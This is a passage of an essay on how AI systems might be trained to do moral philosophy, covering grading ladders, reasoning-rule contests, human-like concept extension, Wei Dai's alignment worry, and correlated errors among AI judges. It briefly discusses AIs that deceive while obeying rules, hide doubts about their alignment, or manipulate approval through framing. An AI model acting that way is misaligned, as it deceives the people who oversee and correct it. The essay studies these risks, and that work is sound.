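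The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can see that the British philosopher Derek Parfit was very good at it, though they couldn't have written his books. If the same holds at every level, each generation can train a slightly better one.

One reader who commented on the essay at Forethought found this premise "not at all obvious". Wine competitions give it some support, since judges routinely assess wines they couldn't make. But Parfit is a convenient example, because a student who knows that philosophers have praised him for decades will easily see his merit. A fairer test would use unsigned papers by unknown authors. The blogger admits that the ability to recognise good philosophy might at some point stop exceeding the ability to do it, but would be surprised if the pattern ended abruptly.

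The ladder also looks like Hume's circle, because good judges are whoever earlier good judges approved. Suppose philosophers in 1850 had done the first grading, and most of them thought it absurd for women to vote. They would have marked down an AI's reasoning for votes for women because they considered the conclusion wildly wrong. Its successors would have learned to avoid the subject or to argue skilfully against votes for women.

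Graders could partly avoid the circularity by planting errors. They could take a sound argument, change the meaning of one word halfway through, and see whether the AI notices. Like the key in Hume's barrel, the flaw is there whatever the graders think of the conclusion. This test can't show whether a premise deserves to be accepted.

Where answers cannot be checked, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and trusting them where they converge. Convergence would be better evidence if each AI's training started with different people as graders, say Kantians for one, utilitarians for another and Buddhist scholars for a third. If all three AIs ended up with the same view of eating meat, the first graders' opinions couldn't explain it. But the AIs might never converge. The blogger accepts that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian,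 but hopes that ethics is like biology, where anyone competent enough can see that evolution is true. Biologists, however, had fossils as evidence when they reached that agreement.

Mistakes on a ladder also accumulate. If each generation has a 5% chance of rewarding something other than better philosophy, such as a confident style, the chance of ten generations without a mistake is only about 60% (0.95^10). Later graders would have trouble noticing a mistake because they learned from it. Forethought's *Project ideas* raises a similar worry about society in general. People whose views have become bad enough may lack the judgment to switch to better ones, and the danger is greater in subjects such as ethics, where there is little in the way of an objective standard.

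### Choosing reasoners by their record

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts about advanced AI, described a different plan in 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. It builds on constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which developers write principles in plain language, such as choosing the less offensive of two responses, and an AI model checks whether answers follow them. Shulman's principles would be rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side, or stating your hypothesis before you see the data.

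Researchers can measure how well such rules work by having AIs follow them on questions with known answers. Shulman cites science as evidence that a single rule can matter. Only about half of the studies in prestigious journals give the same result when repeated, partly because researchers choose the analysis after seeing the data. Some journals now accept or reject a study before anyone knows its results, and the studies they publish this way seem to replicate about as often as they should.

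He wants the set of rules to be small and simple, because nobody could tell whether an enormous one had the desired answers written into it. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the AI fails. Then he would take AIs that follow the rules and extend the same reasoning to harder subjects, including philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan as a competition. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different approaches to reasoning. One might give great weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. The AIs that do best in mathematics, science and forecasting then answer the questions that nobody can check.

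Shulman is optimistic partly because moral disputes have often depended on false claims. Defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. Some opponents of letting women into certain professions said that women didn't want to enter them, and Shulman asks why a ban was needed in that case. An AI with a good record on checkable questions should be excellent at exposing such claims. Exposing them would probably settle many moral disputes, and it requires no special moral skill.

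When both sides of an ethical dispute agree on the facts, an AI's record on checkable questions is much weaker evidence of good judgment, just as a connoisseur's correct attributions are little evidence that they can tell which picture is finer. Two AIs could reason identically except that one gives no weight to the suffering of animals. They would make the same forecasts and prove the same theorems, so their records would match, but they could still disagree about factory farming.

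The competition could even reward the wrong habits for ethics. Untrained intuitions about physics are often mistaken (many people expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one), so a contest in science favours reasoners who distrust intuition. In ethics, intuitions about cases may be most of the evidence we have. A clever AI might work out that its intuitions about cruelty deserve more trust than its intuitions about falling balls, but it could win the contest without doing so.

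Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right way to reason may differ between the two kinds of question, and that moral questions may depend on having the right starting intuitions. The blogger still thinks the plan "seems to get us about as close as we can get". A commenter at Forethought replied that we can do better by considering how the two kinds of question differ and adjusting for it. The blogger then proposed adding questions whose answers we are confident of but cannot check. The commenter thought this was an improvement, but said we should also ask whether the norms an AI reasons by are plausible in their own right.

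The extra questions are hard to choose. Current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad, so nearly every candidate would pass a test made of cases like that. Harder cases would separate the candidates, but we aren't confident about the answers to those.

Shulman also suggests testing AIs on the past, for example by giving one everything people knew in 1900 and seeing whether it could forecast quantum mechanics. Someone could do the same with moral opinion. But he warns that there are few independent questions of this kind. An AI that has been corrected about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons exist, so asking it about nuclear weapons hardly tests it. The great changes in moral opinion are also connected, so an AI that learns that slavery was abolished has a strong hint about how campaigns for other excluded groups turned out.

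### Extending our concepts in our own way

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* does not assume that there are correct moral answers for an AI to find. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, starts from the problem of how a system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on, which engineers call out-of-distribution generalisation. People face this problem too. We know roughly what honesty requires of a shopkeeper, but much less about what it requires of a machine that can predict how each possible wording of a sentence will affect the listener.

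Part of philosophers' work is to extend concepts to such cases. They go back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either when they conflict, until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. This process can change a practice as well as extend it, as when someone who has always eaten meat decides that doing so is wrong.

Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Our existing moral practices may not have a single correct extension to this case, and two people with the same values might extend them differently. We may still want AIs to extend them our way because it is ours, so Carlsmith wants philosophy that is "human-like" rather than "correct". If he is right, teaching it would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching physics. Langford's tasters learned to judge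 a Sauternes in much the same way, and this didn't require a fact about whether Sauternes is better than Burgundy.

Carlsmith thinks very capable AIs will be able to do human-like philosophy, because a good enough predictor can learn how people would extend their own concepts. The harder part is making AIs that do it when it counts, rather than using some other method of their own. Trainers would have trouble telling the difference. Forecasters can practise on short-range predictions, and engineers can test a safety argument where failure does little harm, but he notes that we never get this kind of feedback in ethics. We can see that opinions have changed without knowing whether they have improved.

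Carlsmith's standard is what people would endorse on reflection, but reflection can lead to more than one answer. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman had philosophers stop and think about trolley cases, the order of the cases still affected their verdicts. If we would endorse one view after considering Push first and another after considering Switch first, then our way of doing philosophy gives two answers, and an AI that copies us has to pick one. People also differ in how they reflect. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar one about whose values an AI should serve, and he assumes only that the answer is some human or group of humans.

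He doesn't think AIs have to get all of this exactly right. An AI whose concept of honesty differed a little from ours could still behave honestly wherever it mattered. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that killing people and escaping human control are bad. An AI could ask us about many other questions, and we already survive getting plenty of them wrong. He makes an exception for manipulation. A superintelligent AI might know that we would approve a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It can't ask us which description is fair, because it would have to choose a wording for that question too. It needs a good concept of manipulation, and we don't currently have one to give it.

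Carlsmith suggests that developers collect examples of people reasoning well about live situations, which academic papers rarely contain. He also suggests letting AIs reflect on their own principles under safe conditions to see what they conclude.

### Dai's worry about alignment

Developers also train AIs for alignment, which means making them want what people want, or at least do what people intend. Wei Dai, whom Forethought interviewed about metaphilosophy, has argued that this training may work against philosophical competence.

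He reasons that nobody has a conclusive account of what values are, so a competent thinker should be unsure. Several accounts that remain open imply that an AI shouldn't always do what people want. If there are independent moral facts, an AI should presumably follow them when people get them wrong. If an agent's real values are those it would reach by its own reflection, an AI's real values may not be ours. A philosophically competent AI therefore can't be certain that it ought to be aligned with us. Training for alignment will tend to penalise this doubt, and so the reasoning that leads to it.

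Dai suggests several ways this could go wrong. The AI might settle on a strong anti-realism, because on that view serving people can't be a moral mistake. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts but hide them. He presented the argument as a recent thought and was unsure how much weight to give it.

If he is right, we should be careful about asking an AI whether there are moral facts. One reader of the ladder essay predicted at Forethought that a superintelligence will tell us moral realism is false and that realist philosophers will refuse to believe it. Those philosophers would have some reason to doubt the AI if its training had rewarded that answer. Berenson's attributions raise the same doubt, since he had a share in the profits.

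Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose evolutionary debunking arguments as a possible test. According to these arguments, roughly, natural selection gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, so we have little reason to trust them. Dale and Saad observe that such arguments support drastic changes to human values, and they think an AI that abandons human values on meeting one is probably vulnerable in other ways. Dai worries about an AI that keeps human values. It may have a good reply to the argument, or it may have learned not to think about it, and we can't tell which from its verdict alone.

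One answer to Dai is to have one AI system do philosophical research without acting on it, while others carry out instructions without attempting philosophy themselves. People would read the research and decide what to change. That seems sensible, although it leaves the decision with the people whose judgment the research was supposed to improve.

The conflict may also be milder than Dai suggests. A civil servant can seriously doubt the foundations of political authority and still reliably carry out lawful instructions. She can do so without being certain that obedience is right, as long as she has reasons to obey that hold despite her doubts, such as knowing that she could be wrong. An AI could sincerely hold a similar position. It is an empirical question whether training would produce such an AI or one that merely says the right things.

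### When a hundred judges agree

All these plans look more promising if we can run many AI judges and trust them where they agree. But their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both are wrong in 12%, and the second judge catches half as many of the first one's mistakes.

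A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel with correlated errors is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. In surveys, interviewing five members of one household tells you less than interviewing five strangers. Let each of *n* judges make errors with variance *v*, and let any two judges' errors correlate at *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors is *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent judges has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* shows that the panel is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges.

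A hundred judges correlated at 0.8 provide as much evidence as 100/80.2, or about 1.2, independent judges. Ten judges correlated at 0.2 provide as much as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, which is nearly three times as much as the larger panel. Adding judges soon helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between judges.

Researchers have measured these correlations on tasks that have an answer key. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses and compared their picks with those recorded in the dataset. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labelling products for online shops, used 21 judge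 configurations.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: first of three datasets | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall, and its best member scored 71.8%. Human annotators also share mistakes, but less often. Kohli found the human annotators equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, and the models to between 2.2 and 2.5.

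The GPT, Claude and Grok models in the table were right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues don't know why. Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably reduce shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40), though in *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

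Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but doesn't always improve it. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. This is a reason to agree with Hume that judges should be qualified.

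Independence can even do harm if the judges are wrong more often than right. If five independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority will be right only 32% of the time. Philosophers in 1850 might have been wrong more often than right about votes for women, and consulting more of them separately would then have made a wrong majority more likely.

The average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when the mistakes were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority's verdicts got worse. A panel of moral judges might have such a group on one subject, such as religion, and seem diverse on everything else.

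In ethics, the larger problem is that nobody can calculate *r*. Hossain and colleagues need trusted answers to identify which verdicts are errors. Without them, we can measure only how often judges agree, and two perfect judges agree as often as two judges with identical prejudices. Someone who denies that there are moral facts also has to define moral error for the formula to make sense. They could use Carlsmith's standard and count a verdict as an error if we would reject it on reflection, but we would need to know in advance which verdicts we would reject.

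We could estimate *r* on checkable questions and assume that it is similar on moral ones. That would be a guess, but a better one than assuming independence, since the models learned about both kinds of question from much the same text. If all the ladders use similar models, they would share mistakes too, which counts against Bentham's Bulldog's hope of combining several methods and trusting the answers they share.

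### Judging without feeling

Human critics and AI judges may also differ in their capacity to feel. Hume thought that verdicts on poems and conduct come from sentiment, and Severini makes feeling part of moral understanding. We don't know whether AI systems feel anything. Bentham's Bulldog raises the worry that an AI unable to experience pleasure or pain might not see why pleasure is desirable and pain isn't.

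The blogger first replies that AIs pick up human intuitions from their training text, and that future AIs could mirror the judgments of reflective people. This is right about ordinary cases. We think someone born unable to feel physical pain can still know it is wrong to break somebody's arm, because they know what pain does to other people and have heard from them what it is like.

Their knowledge is second-hand, however, and may not cover new cases. A colour-blind man can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, but he can't sort a new batch of cards by colour. An AI without feelings might likewise be reliable about humiliation at work, which people have often described, and unreliable about a kind of humiliation that nobody has experienced yet. Someone could test this by asking models how people would feel in situations that arose only after the models' training ended, and then asking the people.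 Accurate predictions would suggest that the AI had learned from text whatever feelings contribute to judgment. A sentimentalist who thinks that having the feeling is part of making the judgment, rather than evidence for it, would still say that the AI only reports correctly what a moral judge would say, though a person who needs advice may reasonably not mind.

Even an AI without feelings can show the distortions that feelings cause, since irrelevant emotional stories can shift models' moral verdicts. Models learned from people who are easily moved, and may have learned to answer as if they were moved too.

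The blogger's other reply is that if moral reflection does require consciousness, we should build conscious AIs to do it. According to the essay, most theories of consciousness allow for some kind of conscious digital mind. But we would need to know that we had succeeded, and we don't know how to check whether a machine is conscious. A system trained on human writing will describe pain convincingly whether or not it has felt any. If it could feel pain, it would also have interests of its own, so it would not be a disinterested judge of how people should treat AIs. Before building it, people would have to decide without its help whether getting better moral advice justifies creating something that can suffer.
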